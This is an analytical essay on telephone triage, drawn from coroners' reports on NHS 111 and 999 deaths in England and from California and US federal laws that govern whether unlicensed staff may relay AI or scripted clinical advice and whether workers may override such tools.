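Hannah Royle was 16, had a severe learning disability and did not speak. On 20 June 2020 she was vomiting, and at 15:15 her father rang 111 rather than 999 because he did not want to burden the emergency line during the pandemic. The service told him a primary care doctor would be in touch within 12 hours. At about 18:00 her mother rang to say that Hannah was still retching and couldn't keep fluids down, that her abdomen was "tight as a drum" and that she might have a blockage.

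The second call handler worked through the abdominal pain pathway and recorded three "not sure" answers. He consulted the clinical advisor on duty, who told him to ask further questions. He then told the mother to take Hannah to A&E. Hannah's heart stopped in the car. Her stomach had twisted, and she died on 1 July. The coroner recorded a death from natural causes to which neglect had contributed (Henderson, 2021, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths*).

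On the first call, the failure was the decision not to escalate. A patient who cannot answer questions is a clear case of difficulty in getting information, and both the ambulance service and NHS Digital accepted that the call should have gone to a clinician. On the second call, the handler did seek clinical help, though the coroner found that neither handler had completed the questions correctly. Much of the failure on the second call lay with the clinical advisor. She left the call with the handler, who already did not know how to proceed, and what she knew about Hannah came through him. NHS Digital thought a clinician should have taken over both calls.

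The coroner also criticised the abdominal pain pathway as insufficiently robust. NHS Digital reviewed it with two medical royal colleges, which recommended no further changes. NHS Digital's position is more convincing than the coroner's here, because a pathway that relies on a patient's description of pain was the wrong one for Hannah, however well written. NHS Digital is less convincing on the coroner's complaint that the service makes no allowance for disability. It replied that a blanket rule for people with learning disabilities would be neither safe nor appropriate and that the complex call process already covers them, but that process failed on both of Hannah's calls.

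Henderson called the clinical advisor's skill and expertise "wholly inadequate" because she had no recent or relevant experience as an emergency department nurse. The ambulance service required two years' experience but no particular specialty, and argued that a varied workforce suits a varied range of calls. That is reasonable for the service as a whole, but a health advisor who asks for help usually gets one clinician and cannot tell whether that person's experience fits the case.

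Hannah's parents told the inquest that they would have rung 999 if they had known that 111 call handlers needed no healthcare qualification. Henderson thought the title "health advisor" was misleading for the same reason. Callers who believe they are already speaking to a professional have little reason to insist on a transfer to one.

### Oliver Shelley: an escalation into a queue

After Hannah's death, South East Coast Ambulance Service sent its call handlers new guidance on complex calls and added the subject to the skills that mentors must check. On 22 July 2024 the parents of 17-year-old Oliver Shelley rang 999 in the same service's area. They said they feared meningitis and described vomiting, a reduced level of consciousness and a rash that did not fade under pressure. The call handler, who was also using NHS Pathways, could not settle on a main symptom, asked a senior colleague with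 no clinical training whether the tool had a meningitis pathway, and put the case in the queue for a clinician.

The call handler told the parents to expect a callback within 20 minutes, but it came after 1 hour and 41 minutes (Henderson, 2026, *Oliver Shelley*). By then they had driven their son to hospital, where he died that night of meningococcal septicaemia. The jury did not find that the delay had caused his death.

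NHS Pathways has no meningitis pathway because it works from symptoms. Instead, more than 100 of its pathways include questions about this kind of rash, so that the tool can pick up the illness even when nobody suspects it. NHS England found that if the call handler had chosen behaviour change, rash, vomiting or headache as the main problem, the answers would have led to a Category 2 ambulance, the second most urgent response. Escalation slowed the response in this case, because it put the call in a queue that led to a late phone call.

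The call handler had roughly followed one of the triggers, since the caller could not prioritise a symptom. But that trigger applies only when no symptom threatens the airway, breathing or circulation, and staff must also put reduced consciousness ahead of other symptoms. The ambulance service accepted that the handling of the call did not comply. So the failure was in when and to whom the call handler escalated, and then in the wait. In its letter, NHS England expects immediate clinical input, but only on the assumption that there are no operational delays, which each service must manage for itself.

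South East Coast now tells staff to involve a clinician earlier when symptoms are multiple or unclear, and has brought in software to move higher-risk patients up the clinical queue. Earlier escalation will lengthen that queue unless the service adds clinicians or the software sorts it well.

Henderson raised the question of job titles again in this report, this time about "emergency medical advisor", the title this service gave its 999 call handlers. NHS England replied that the 111 specification sets one title and that 999 services choose their own. It did not address whether either title misleads the public. Oliver's parents had rung 999, which Hannah's parents said they would have done, and they too reached someone without clinical training.

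### Shanté Turay-Thomas and Theo Tuikubulau: the tool's ranking

Escalation depends on an advisor having a reason for doubt, and she may have none if the tool ranks a dangerous condition too low. Shanté Turay-Thomas died in September 2018 after a severe allergic reaction. The coroner's concerns, which NHS Digital quoted in its reply, included several errors by staff on the 111 call, such as a call handler not asking to speak to Shanté herself. But the tool, NHS Pathways, also put the symptoms of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, in Category 2, and the coroner considered that they needed Category 1. Even without the staff errors, the call would have produced the lower ranking. NHS England led a review of the categories, and the tool's maker changed this one in October 2019.

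The coroner noted that the 999 service would not correct a category set by 111 unless a 999 clinician had spoken to the patient. NHS Digital answered that 999 "is not designed or intended to be a 'safety net' for 111".

In December 2018, after the death of Susan Longden, another coroner raised the same problem of call handlers not speaking to the patient. NHS Digital replied that training already emphasised this. In January 2020 it took a more useful step by adding a question to the tool that prompts call handlers to ask whether they can speak to the patient. Until then, they had to remember to ask and be confident enough to do so.

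The coroner in the Withey case went further and suggested that the software could scan the notes call handlers type in a free-text box and raise a red flag when they contained signs of sepsis. Worwood refused in 2019. He said the notes might contradict the recorded answers, which would leave a non-clinical worker with an unclear disposition, and that staff without medical knowledge could not be relied on to write accurate descriptions. He also thought there was not yet enough evidence to use AI for this safely, though he left open that there might be one day. Such a system would flag some signs of sepsis that the advisor had not recognised, but only if she had thought them worth typing.

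Theo Tuikubulau was three when he died of sepsis in July 2022. In the days before, his mother had rung both 111 and 999. She said his lips had turned "a little blue" and he was fighting for every breath. In Devon, 111 used NHS Pathways and 999 used the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a commercial tool. Wiltshire (2026), in *Theo Tuikubulau*, found that this information led to a Category 1 ambulance through MPDS and a Category 2 ambulance through NHS Pathways. Witnesses told the inquest that staff had triaged the calls correctly on both systems, so on that evidence the difference came from the tools and their questions.

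NHS England acknowledged the variation in September 2025. In March 2026 it told the coroner that neither system needed changing, because both would give the highest category to a child who was fighting for breath and drifting in and out of consciousness. The coroner asked how this fitted with what the inquest had heard. NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), sent that June, reported that in test calls both systems produced Category 1 if the call handler recorded the child as not fully conscious.

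If a conscious child is fighting for breath and the caller says so at the start, MPDS assigns the call to Category 1. Under NHS Pathways, the call handler asks a few more questions, such as whether the trouble came on quickly, to decide between Category 1 and Category 2. NHS England defends its threshold by pointing out that a Category 1 response for every child with any blueness would slow down help for the sickest. That is a fair reason for having a threshold, but it does not explain why the threshold should depend on which number a parent dials.

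The answer also gives the call handler more responsibility. She has to know that a child under five who is drifting in and out of consciousness counts as unconscious, even if he is awake when she asks. If she cannot tell, the June letter first requires her to get immediate clinical support, but then describes planned advice to services that would allow that support to come from "a call handling supervisor or clinician". Oliver Shelley's call handler consulted a supervisor without clinical training.

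### When responsibility passes

Thomas Mallinson, a 79-year-old with diabetes and kidney disease, fell ill with vomiting and diarrhoea on 17 November 2024. Over the next four days his wife contacted his GP practice, 111 and 999. An ambulance crew examined him on the Monday, found normal readings and left him at home. A GP prescribed medicine by phone on the Tuesday. On the Wednesday 111 booked a GP callback that never came. His wife rang 999 just before midnight and was told that a doctor from Cumbria Health, the out-of-hours GP provider, would call within two hours. She waited until four in the morning. He reached hospital on the Thursday and died two days later.

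In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the coroner Nicholas Shaw (2025) concluded that delay amounting to neglect was a major cause of Mr Mallinson's death, and that he would most likely have survived if he had reached hospital in time. The main failures were the missed callbacks and the remote GP assessment, which the coroner thought should have been face to face, rather than a faulty disposition. Shaw asked the organisations involved, "where does responsibility lie?"

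North West Ambulance Service (2025), which runs both 111 and 999 in the area, answered that its responsibility ends once another provider accepts the referral. Cumbria Health's *Coroners Regulation 28 Report* (2025) states that Cumbria Health is responsible for a case once the case enters its system. In practice these are much the same, because referrals arrive electronically and Cumbria Health does not cap their number, so it seems to accept a case simply by receiving it. Neither organisation suggested that responsibility transfers only when a clinician rings back. By their own accounts, then, Cumbria Health was responsible for the case through the night, though a court deciding a compensation claim would not have to adopt their view.

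The service holding the risk could not always act on it. Cumbria Health's clinicians were visiting patients as well as working through the calls. One tried to ring Mrs Mallinson at about six in the morning but was called away to a more urgent case. The ambulance service did not know that the callback had failed and had no process for finding out. It can pass more than 200 such cases a day to out-of-hours providers and considers it impossible to follow up each one.

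A safer arrangement already existed for callers allocated one of the two less urgent categories of ambulance. When the ambulance service asks Cumbria Health to check whether such a patient really needs the ambulance, both services can still see the case. Cumbria Health has 30 or 60 minutes to respond, depending on the category. If it misses the limit, its control room hands the case back, and the ambulance service also makes its own check. Mr Mallinson had no ambulance allocated, so nobody was monitoring how long he waited. Cumbria Health has since introduced welfare calls to patients whose callbacks are late overnight, and it moves anyone who seems to be getting worse to the front of the queue.

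Carlisle Central Practice's *Regulation 28 Response* (2025) denied that the surgery had contributed to the death. It complained that 111 had booked the Wednesday callback at 17:42 for a slot at 17:45, and blamed the lack of "a single clear point of accountability". Yet Shaw reports an acknowledgement at the inquest that the practice's advice on the Monday to call back the next day was wrong. The Department of Health and Social Care (2025) replied with its plans for reforming urgent care, but did not say who is responsible for a patient who moves between services. It therefore remains unclear who was looking after Mr Mallinson that week, although it is known who held the case at three in the morning.

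The health advisor's part is to tell the caller when to expect a callback, usually on behalf of people whose workload she cannot see. If the caller rings again, 999 staff at North West Ambulance Service get an automatic alert about any contact in the past 24 hours, but 111 staff do not, so the service relies on callers to mention earlier contact. Yet Marincowitz and colleagues found that triage during the pandemic underused warning signs, including repeated contact.

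Time limits can also add up. In 2019 the coroner in the Withey case asked whether the NHS could replace the separate limits for 111 and the out-of-hours provider with a single target, such as seeing the patient within two hours. NHS Digital said this was a question for NHS England. Waiting for an ambulance raises the same difficulty. In *Yunus Hoque* (Myers, 2026), the coroner warned North West Ambulance Service about a child's long wait after a 111 call. The delay had not contributed to the death, but the service had no system for ringing families back when an ambulance would be much later than promised (InquestIQ, 2026). A child's condition can worsen enough to need a higher-priority response while everyone still believes that help is on its way.

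### Lines where nurses take the calls

On Australia's Healthdirect helpline, registered nurses assess callers, so nobody without clinical training has to recognise that a case is beyond them before a clinician hears about it. That is the step that failed on Hannah Royle's first call. A nurse would probably also have seen the danger in Oliver Shelley's rash without a pathway called meningitis. She would still have to judge when to send for an ambulance or a doctor, but she could draw on her own training.

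The English evidence gives less reason to expect that nurses would miss fewer emergencies overall. The clinical advisor in Hannah's case was a nurse. In the comparison by Sexton and colleagues, clinicians, most of them nurses, rated more of the sickest patients as able to wait than health advisors did.

A nurse-staffed line also needs a clinician for every call. If there are too few nurses, callers wait at the start, before anyone has asked whether the patient is conscious and breathing. On 111, callers should wait for a clinician only after they have passed that check. Oliver Shelley's parents had reported his reduced consciousness, but he still went into the queue.

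## May unlicensed staff give clinical advice that an AI tool produces?

A state's licensing law reserves certain acts, such as diagnosing an illness, for people who hold a professional licence. Anyone else who does them is practising without a licence, even if the advice is right and the patient recovers. A professional licence belongs to a person, unlike the software licence that NHS 111 providers sign.

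In the United States, each state writes its own rules. California allows only licensed humans to practise medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) states that AI may not practise medicine. Doctors may still use AI if the care meets the standard of a reasonably careful doctor. Nursing and other professions also have acts that only their members may perform.

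An unlicensed person who uses a script or a computer is still unlicensed. If a clerk tells a caller that her chest pain can wait until Monday, that is advice about the caller's condition, whether the clerk thought of it or read it from a screen. It is hard to say which part of the call is reserved for licensed staff. Anyone may ask a caller where it hurts and type in the answer, but working out what the answer means for the caller's care usually requires a licence.

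### Clerks and medical assistants on the phone

California draws that line for health insurers' telephone advice services in section 1348.8 of its Health and Safety Code. Unlicensed staff may ask a caller questions on behalf of a licensed colleague, in order to refer the caller to that colleague. They may not use the answers to assess or advise the caller, or to decide when the caller needs to see a professional. They also may not use a job title that would lead a reasonable person to think they hold a licence. The coroner made that complaint about the title "health advisor" after Hannah Royle's death. Under California's rule, a health advisor could ask a caller the NHS Pathways questions but could not tell the caller the disposition.

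The state's guidance on medical assistants, the unlicensed staff who support doctors in clinics, is similar. They may not triage callers on their own, because the law does not authorise them to interpret data or diagnose symptoms. The American Association of Medical Assistants, their professional body, accepts that its members may not triage, but it distinguishes triage from "screening", in which an assistant follows a doctor-approved protocol and passes on its wording without adding her own judgement.

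That distinction would allow a clerk to work from a good script, but it is hard to keep to on a real call. Even with a fixed-rule tool, the health advisors whom Turnbull and colleagues observed had to work out what a parent meant by saying yes to "floppy and lifeless". An assistant who used no judgement would send an ambulance for every sleepy child whose parent said yes, but rephrasing the question would already involve interpreting symptoms.

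Practice also varies within the United States. Many 911 dispatchers have no clinical licence and use scripted protocols to decide how urgently to send an ambulance.

### What AB 1979 forbids

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, a law on AI in health care, on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), adds section 22758.5 to the state's Business and Professions Code. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight. It applies to health facilities such as hospitals, to clinics, and to the offices of solo doctors and group practices. It does not list insurers' advice lines, but section 1348.8 already covers those.

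The act bars these organisations from using a tool that includes AI to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct unlicensed personnel" in any clinical function that the law reserves to licence holders, or to perform one of those functions independently. Trainees may use these tools in a supervised course while working towards a licence. The act's official digest, which CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, mentions only the ban on tools performing these functions independently, so anyone who relies on it will miss the ban on directing unlicensed staff, which matters most to clerks.

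The act defines the reserved functions by reference to existing licensing law, which already barred clerks from performing them. It adds a rule aimed at the organisation and its software, so a hospital can no longer argue that an unlicensed worker was safe to do the job because a capable machine was supervising her.

The organisation has a separate duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. Holland & Knight summarise this as the clinician making the final call, which is stronger than the enacted wording. If a nurse accepts every recommendation without thinking, nobody breaches the duty as long as she was able to disagree. The duty does not cover a clerk who doubts a recommendation, and Newsom vetoed AB 2575, a companion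 bill that would have protected workers who disagree with a tool.

The section exempts automated systems used for documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as messages about updates to a patient's records, reminders, and help for patients looking for information. The rest of the act extends California's medical confidentiality law to businesses that offer health chatbots to consumers.

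Enforcement is limited. Doctors who break the rules answer to the state's two medical boards. Where a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant licensing board may ask a court for an injunction or restraining order. The section sets no fine for a hospital or clinic, though it preserves any remedies that boards and enforcement agencies already have. Holland & Knight describes violations as unprofessional conduct, a term the section does not use. The Medical Board of California expected minor costs from the bill but possibly major litigation costs if it pursued an injunction, which gives it a reason to hesitate before seeking one.

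### What changed between July and September

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) attaches the 2 July version of the bill. Lawmakers changed several parts before Newsom signed it.

| | Version of 2 July | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support system | An automated decision system or generative AI whose output informs decisions on the provision, timing or course of care | An AI system whose output aids decisions on the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment |
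| Booking, reminders, patient education and payments | No specific exclusion from that definition | Excluded, as far as doing the task needs no licence |
| Hospitals and clinics that break the rules | Sanctions under the laws that license them | No sanction specified |
| Doctors who break the rules | Medical boards | Medical boards |

The July definition was broader because "automated decision system" includes software built on statistical modelling or data analytics, which may not count as AI. SB 503, a companion law on bias, uses the new, narrower definition. But that definition applies only to the duty to protect licensed staff's judgement. In both versions, the ban on directing unlicensed staff depends on whether the tool "includes artificial intelligence".

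The loss of sanctions on hospitals and clinics probably matters more, because they choose the software and decide who answers the phone. The bill had already lost a clause that treated violations as unfair competition. Losing that clause may have a limited effect, since a claimant could still try to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business act.

### Three clerks

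Suppose a patient rings a clinic to book a check-up, and the clerk offers a time suggested by an AI tool that predicts which patients are likely to miss their appointments. Booking an appointment needs no licence, so the ban does not stop the clinic from using the tool, even if it works badly. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) describes a model of this type at the University of California, San Francisco, which led to disadvantaged patients being double-booked more often than others.

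The answer changes if the software selects Thursday based on the patient's symptoms. The clinic can then no longer rely on the exclusion for booking, because the software is assessing how long he can safely wait.

In the second case, a caller describes a headache, the clerk types it in, a model trained on past cases rates the call as able to wait until tomorrow, and the clerk reads this out. The tool is plainly AI. On insurers' advice lines, California treats deciding when a caller needs to be seen as work for licensed staff. A court would probably take the same view of a clinic, in which case the clinic would have used AI to guide an unlicensed person in work reserved for licensed staff.

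If the clerk only passed on a message, as the clinic might argue, then the software made the assessment, which the second half of the ban forbids. The exemption for communication is unlikely to cover the arrangement either, because rating the urgency of a headache takes professional judgement, even if reading out the result does not.

A clinic could make the call lawful by having a nurse look at the answers and the rating and decide for herself whether the caller can wait. The clerk would then ring back to relay the nurse's decision, and the clinic would owe the nurse the duty to take reasonable steps to let her exercise independent judgement. If it gave her only a few seconds for each case, she could argue that it had breached that duty.

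The third clerk follows a fixed-rule script on a screen, much as a health advisor does with NHS Pathways. California defines AI as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A decision tree does not do this in the ordinary sense, because the output for each answer was written in advance. So AB 1979 probably does not apply.

*AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, leaves some doubt about whether rule-based software counts as AI. It contrasts conventional programs, which follow pre-programmed rules, with generative models, which learn from examples. But it also describes AI as using sets of rules to turn inputs into outputs, and its history of AI in health care includes ELIZA, a rule-based therapy chatbot from the 1960s. Lawyers on either side could quote it, but the statutory definition should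 carry more weight than a committee's background notes.

Even if the script falls outside AB 1979, ordinary licensing law still applies to the clerk. If only licensed staff may decide how soon a caller needs care, she may not do it with a flowchart either. A regulator would have to prove different things, though, because it could not use AB 1979's specific ban, which applies to the organisation.

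It is less clear whether the ban applies to tools that combine AI with fixed rules. The ban covers any tool that "includes" AI, so a whole product could fall under the act if it uses a language model to turn a caller's speech into answers for a decision tree, even though fixed rules still choose the disposition. Shaw and colleagues regard such combinations as typical of AI-enabled triage, so the question is likely to come up.

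### The argument over the bill

The California Nurses Association, which sponsored AB 1979, argues in its leaflet *A.B. 1979* (2026) that health care employers use AI to replace nurses or to guide lower-paid staff through nurses' work. It cites AI agents promoted as $9-an-hour replacements for registered nurses. An AI system holds no licence and no board can discipline it, so in the union's view an employer who uses one for licensed work is enabling "unlicensed practice by machines". The union wanted a "human in command" who makes the decision, because it regards a human who only signs off on the machine's work as a false safeguard.

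The point about discipline is a good one because a nursing board can suspend a nurse who gives dangerous advice but has no such power over a clerk or a model. The union's interest in preserving nursing jobs does not make the argument wrong.

Mia Bonta, the bill's author, cited as evidence the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which used a deliberately biased model. Its results are a reason to be wary of faulty AI, but the people the model misled were licensed. The experiment does not show that clerks would do worse, and it counts against relying on a licensed reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes, as the act's duty on independent judgement does.

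Hospital groups focused on how the bill would affect licensed staff. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, wrote to Assembly members in May for the California Hospital Association, which represents nearly 400 hospitals and health systems. He argued that the bill's definitions would cover ordinary alerts in Epic, a widely used electronic records system, and scores that warn of a patient's deterioration. He also objected that the bill would require hospitals to "ensure" that clinicians used their own judgement, which only the clinicians themselves can do. In June, the association objected in a second letter, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), that the bill still did not separate AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them.

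These objections had merit against earlier versions of the bill. The April version would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, but lawmakers deleted that requirement in the July amendments. The duty to "ensure" became a duty to take reasonable steps. An Epic alert that uses AI to help a doctor with a diagnosis still falls within the enacted definition, but the hospital only has to leave the doctor able to disagree with it.

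The California Board of Behavioral Sciences lists Epic as opposing the bill and Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider and insurer, as opposing it unless amended. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 15 in May, and in September National Nurses United welcomed its final passage in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*.

Neither of the hospital association's letters argued that AI should be allowed to direct unlicensed staff. Farouk asked lawmakers to remove the whole section containing the ban on this practice, but all his reasons concerned tools that clinicians use. The ban survived with little change from its March wording, which suggests that few opponents thought it worth fighting, or at least that few wanted to defend the practice in public.

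### Illinois names triage directly

An Illinois bill, *HB4804* (2026), is more explicit about triage. It would amend the state's Nurse Practice Act to bar AI from carrying out nursing assessments. AI could contribute to a triage decision only if a nurse reviewed and approved the result, and nurses would have to check every output themselves before relying on it. Representative Bob Morgan filed the bill on 2 February 2026, and the House referred it to the Rules Committee four days later, the last action in the Illinois General Assembly's record.

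This would settle the second clerk's case without a court having to decide whether an urgency rating is a reserved act, because the clerk could relay the rating once a nurse had approved it. It would also be expensive. Most NHS 111 calls never reach a clinical advisor, but a similar service built on AI would need a nurse to review every call.

### Why the same work is lawful in England

English law mainly protects professional titles, such as registered nurse and paramedic. It reserves few acts to the people who hold them, and telephone triage is not one of those acts. Instead, an organisation set up to provide triage by phone must register with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services. Its health advisors therefore need their employer's training and a clinician within reach, but no professional licence.

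Unlike California's licensing law, this gives England a recognised role for workers with ten weeks of training who are neither clerks nor nurses. In the comparison by Sexton and colleagues, these workers showed no sign of missing more emergencies than clinicians do, but they overstated urgency far more often. A licensing rule would have put a clinician on Hannah Royle's first call, but it would also make every caller with a sore throat wait for a clinician.

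All of that experience comes from a fixed-rule tool that clinicians wrote and that tends towards caution. A trained model might be less cautious, or cautious in the wrong places, and nobody has measured how health advisors would perform with one. In California, AB 1979 would be an obstacle for a clinic that switched to a trained model. In England, the model would have to meet medical device rules, but licensing law would not stop health advisors from relaying its recommendations.

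## May the worker depart from the recommendation?

An override is advice that departs from the tool's recommendation, and it can direct the caller to more or less urgent care. A health advisor could send a caller to A&E when the tool recommends a GP appointment within three days, or tell a caller that a GP will do when it recommends an ambulance. Services have good reason to treat these two kinds of override differently.

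A disposition reflects the dangers that the tool's questions could not rule out. To recommend more urgent care, an advisor needs only a reason to distrust a reassuring result, such as hearing that the caller is too breathless to finish his sentences. Recommending less urgent care takes clinical knowledge, because the advisor has to rule out a danger that the tool could not. For example, a caller with chest pain who sounds calm may still be having a heart attack.

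In the COVID-19 figures from Yorkshire, about one in 18 people whom triage marked as urgent died or needed organ support within 30 days, compared with one in 78 of those given low-urgency advice. If an advisor overrode triage at random, on average one in every 18 callers she moved down would be such a patient, but she would have to move 78 callers up to reach one. A real advisor would probably choose better, and a delay would not have harmed all of these patients. Even so, her instincts would have to be very good before she could safely move callers down.

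Staff should not be free to move people up whenever they like, because each of the other 77 callers would take the time of a clinician or an ambulance crew while somebody sicker might be waiting. NHS England made a similar argument when it defended its threshold for Category 1 ambulances.

### Who may change a disposition on NHS 111

Health advisors have very little control over a disposition once it appears. They could not lower its urgency at the sites Turnbull and colleagues observed, and it is less clear whether they may raise it themselves. NHS Digital objected to call handlers acting unprompted in the context of adrenaline injectors, but the same reasoning would count against an advisor who upgraded a caller on a hunch. The approved way to disagree, in either direction, is to bring in a clinician.

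The RCGP, the GPs' professional body, says clinicians on these calls can advise the call handler or take over the call. A clinician who takes over can lower or raise the urgency of the recommendation, because she is allowed to use her own knowledge as well as the tool. Clinical advisors seem to use that freedom, judging by how often they advised home care in the Yorkshire study of calls about children.

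The tool's maker decides which calls health advisors can complete and which need a clinician, and can change this. Women and girls over 16 who wanted emergency contraception used to have to speak to a clinician. In a 2025 update, release 47.2.0, NHS Pathways let health advisors complete these calls, following changes at NHS 111 Online. The advisors gained no discretion, because they still have to follow the tool's questions.

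Even a qualified professional who disagrees with a disposition has to use the right channel. Under Pharmacy First, an NHS scheme in England, pharmacists treat some common conditions, but sometimes a patient needs more than a pharmacist can offer. Community Pharmacy Devon's *Pharmacy First Referrals Requiring Escalation* advises pharmacists who want NHS 111's help to ring it themselves rather than ask the patient to, choose the option for healthcare professionals and hand the patient over to the clinical service. A patient who rings is likely to go through health advisor triage again and may be directed back, since a fixed-rule tool has no answer option for a pharmacist's opinion.

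### The federal bill in the United States

American nurses' unions have campaigned for a legal right to override AI recommendations. Senator Edward Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S.2997) in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, and it is still in committee. It would require employers that use clinical decision-support tools to let a health care professional override an output when she judges this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. She would have to act within her scope of practice, meaning the work her professional role permits.

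Employers would also have to train professionals in when and how to override the tools, and set up a committee on the tools with at least as many non-managers as managers. They could not share data showing how often a particular professional departs from the tool, except with patients or in legal proceedings. They also could not punish a professional for a proper override, and punishment would include a poor performance review or a worse shift pattern.

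The bill covers tools based on clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data, so a fixed-rule tool like NHS Pathways would count. But a health advisor who used it in an American call centre probably would not qualify as a health care professional, which the bill defines as someone "licensed, registered, or certified" under federal or state law to provide health care services. Ten weeks of training and an employer's assessments do not meet that definition. The definition also includes people whom another law exempts from needing a licence, but the unlicensed staff on California's insurance advice lines have no such exemption, and California law bars them from advising callers. A 911 dispatcher might have a better claim if her state certifies dispatchers, because the bill counts assessing people's health as a health care service.

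The bill makes an exception for health plan staff who decide coverage, apparently whether or not they hold a licence. So a clerk who rejected software's advice to refuse payment might be protected, but a clerk who rejected its advice to tell a caller with chest pain to wait would not be. Even the first clerk may not be protected, because the right depends on acting within a scope of practice, which is hard to define for someone without a professional role.

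Section 202 does reach unlicensed staff. It forbids retaliation against "any individual" working for a covered employer who seeks help from the employer, a union or a public body with a concern related to one of these tools. A clerk who asks a nurse to look at a recommendation that worries her has arguably sought such help. If her employer retaliated, a court could award her between $10,000 and $100,000 for each violation, compared with $5,000 to $20,000 for a professional whose employer punished her for an override. However, the bill covers only employers with at least one health care professional working for them, so it would not cover a call centre staffed entirely by clerks.

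### California's vetoed bill

AB 2575 was narrower, and several of its provisions changed or disappeared as it moved through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an early version would have barred employers from using technology to replace a worker's professional judgment in patient care. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) summarises the April version without that ban, but with a requirement that employers tell staff that a worker providing direct patient care could override the tool. The June amendments in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) removed the notice requirement. The amended bill was mainly a ban on retaliation, along with a right to information about the tools and a limit on one defence that toolmakers and hospitals could use in court.

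The table compares the June version with the federal bill.

| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575, June version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose overrides it protects | Licensed, registered or certified professionals, and health-plan staff who decide coverage | Workers providing direct patient care within their scope of practice |
| Tools covered | Those based on clinical guidelines or on training data | Those derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI |
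| When punishment is unlawful | If the employer acted because of the override | If the employer acted solely because of the override, or of the worker's reliance on the tool |
| Who hears complaints of retaliation | US Department of Labor or a federal court | California Labor Commissioner |
| Unlicensed staff who raise a concern | Protected | No specific protection |

The phrase "a worker providing direct patient care" could, on its own, include someone who advises callers by phone. But the bill protected the worker only if she was using professional judgment within her scope of practice, which it tied to the part of California law that governs the health professions. A clerk who claimed the protection would have to argue that her scope included deciding how urgently a caller needs care. That part of the law gives her no such authority, so her complaint would amount to admitting that she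 had practised without a licence.

Under the June version, anyone, licensed or not, who used a tool or saw its outputs could ask the employer for a summary of how it worked, its known risks and the patients it was meant for. A clerk could have learned that a model was unreliable for children, but she would have had no protection if she refused to relay its advice about a child.

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight, he did so because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care.

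The objection to "solely" is fair. A hospital that disciplines a nurse after an override can usually cite another reason as well, such as incomplete notes or a late arrival, and one genuine extra reason could defeat her complaint. But that is a reason to strengthen the bill. The federal bill uses "because" and takes its burden of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the worker has to show that her override contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

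The worry about expertise is harder to answer, and it applies to the federal bill too, since federal labour investigators know no more medicine than California's. The federal wording helps a little, because an investigator has to decide whether the nurse judged the override appropriate for the patient, which is easier than deciding whether she was right.

The veto divided opinion much as the bill had. Before the Senate vote, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition of opponents, argued that health care providers use AI to assist with care and not to make care decisions. If so, a ban on punishing staff for disagreeing with AI should have little effect on a well-run hospital. National Nurses United's statement, carried by Targeted News Service, called the veto "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. That goes too far,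 because the veto did not change existing law and, as Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), clinicians' professional duties remain. Her own, more careful criticism is that AB 1979, which Newsom signed the same day, leaves judgment with the clinician but does not settle what happens when using it means resisting a system that the hospital has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

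### How employers discourage departures

An employer can make overrides rare without forbidding them. NHS 111 services audit their advisors' calls, and an auditor who checks whether the advisor asked the questions properly and relayed the disposition faithfully will mark a departure as an error even if it helped the caller. The auditor can hear the call but doesn't know what happened to the patient, so she has little choice. Training can have the same effect. Two NHS 111 sites, for example, taught staff to present the disposition as the only option.

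A target for call length would also discourage staff from doubting a recommendation, though less obviously, because probing further or waiting for a clinician takes time. Sexton and colleagues' study found a link between short calls and missed hospital admissions. It did not test targets or prove that haste caused the errors, but the link is a reason to be careful about rewarding speed.

Software can now also score the call. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, said her hoarse voice had made her struggle with technology that scored her empathy (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Unless she holds a clinical licence, AB 2575 would probably not have protected her if she had doubted a recommendation.

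SB 947, which Newsom signed and which takes effect in July 2027, may also help workers in her position. It applies to hospitals and other employers, whatever licences their staff hold. Holland & Knight explains that an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone on the basis of software output alone, and that a person must support the decision with other evidence. So a clinic could not dismiss a clerk merely because a program had flagged her for straying from the script, but it could if a supervisor listened to the recording and agreed.

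The best-known allegation that an employer held staff to a prediction comes from health insurance. nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, uses data on past patients to estimate how long someone will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from it. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to average stays, staff would have had more room in individual cases but would have had to offset long stays with short ones.

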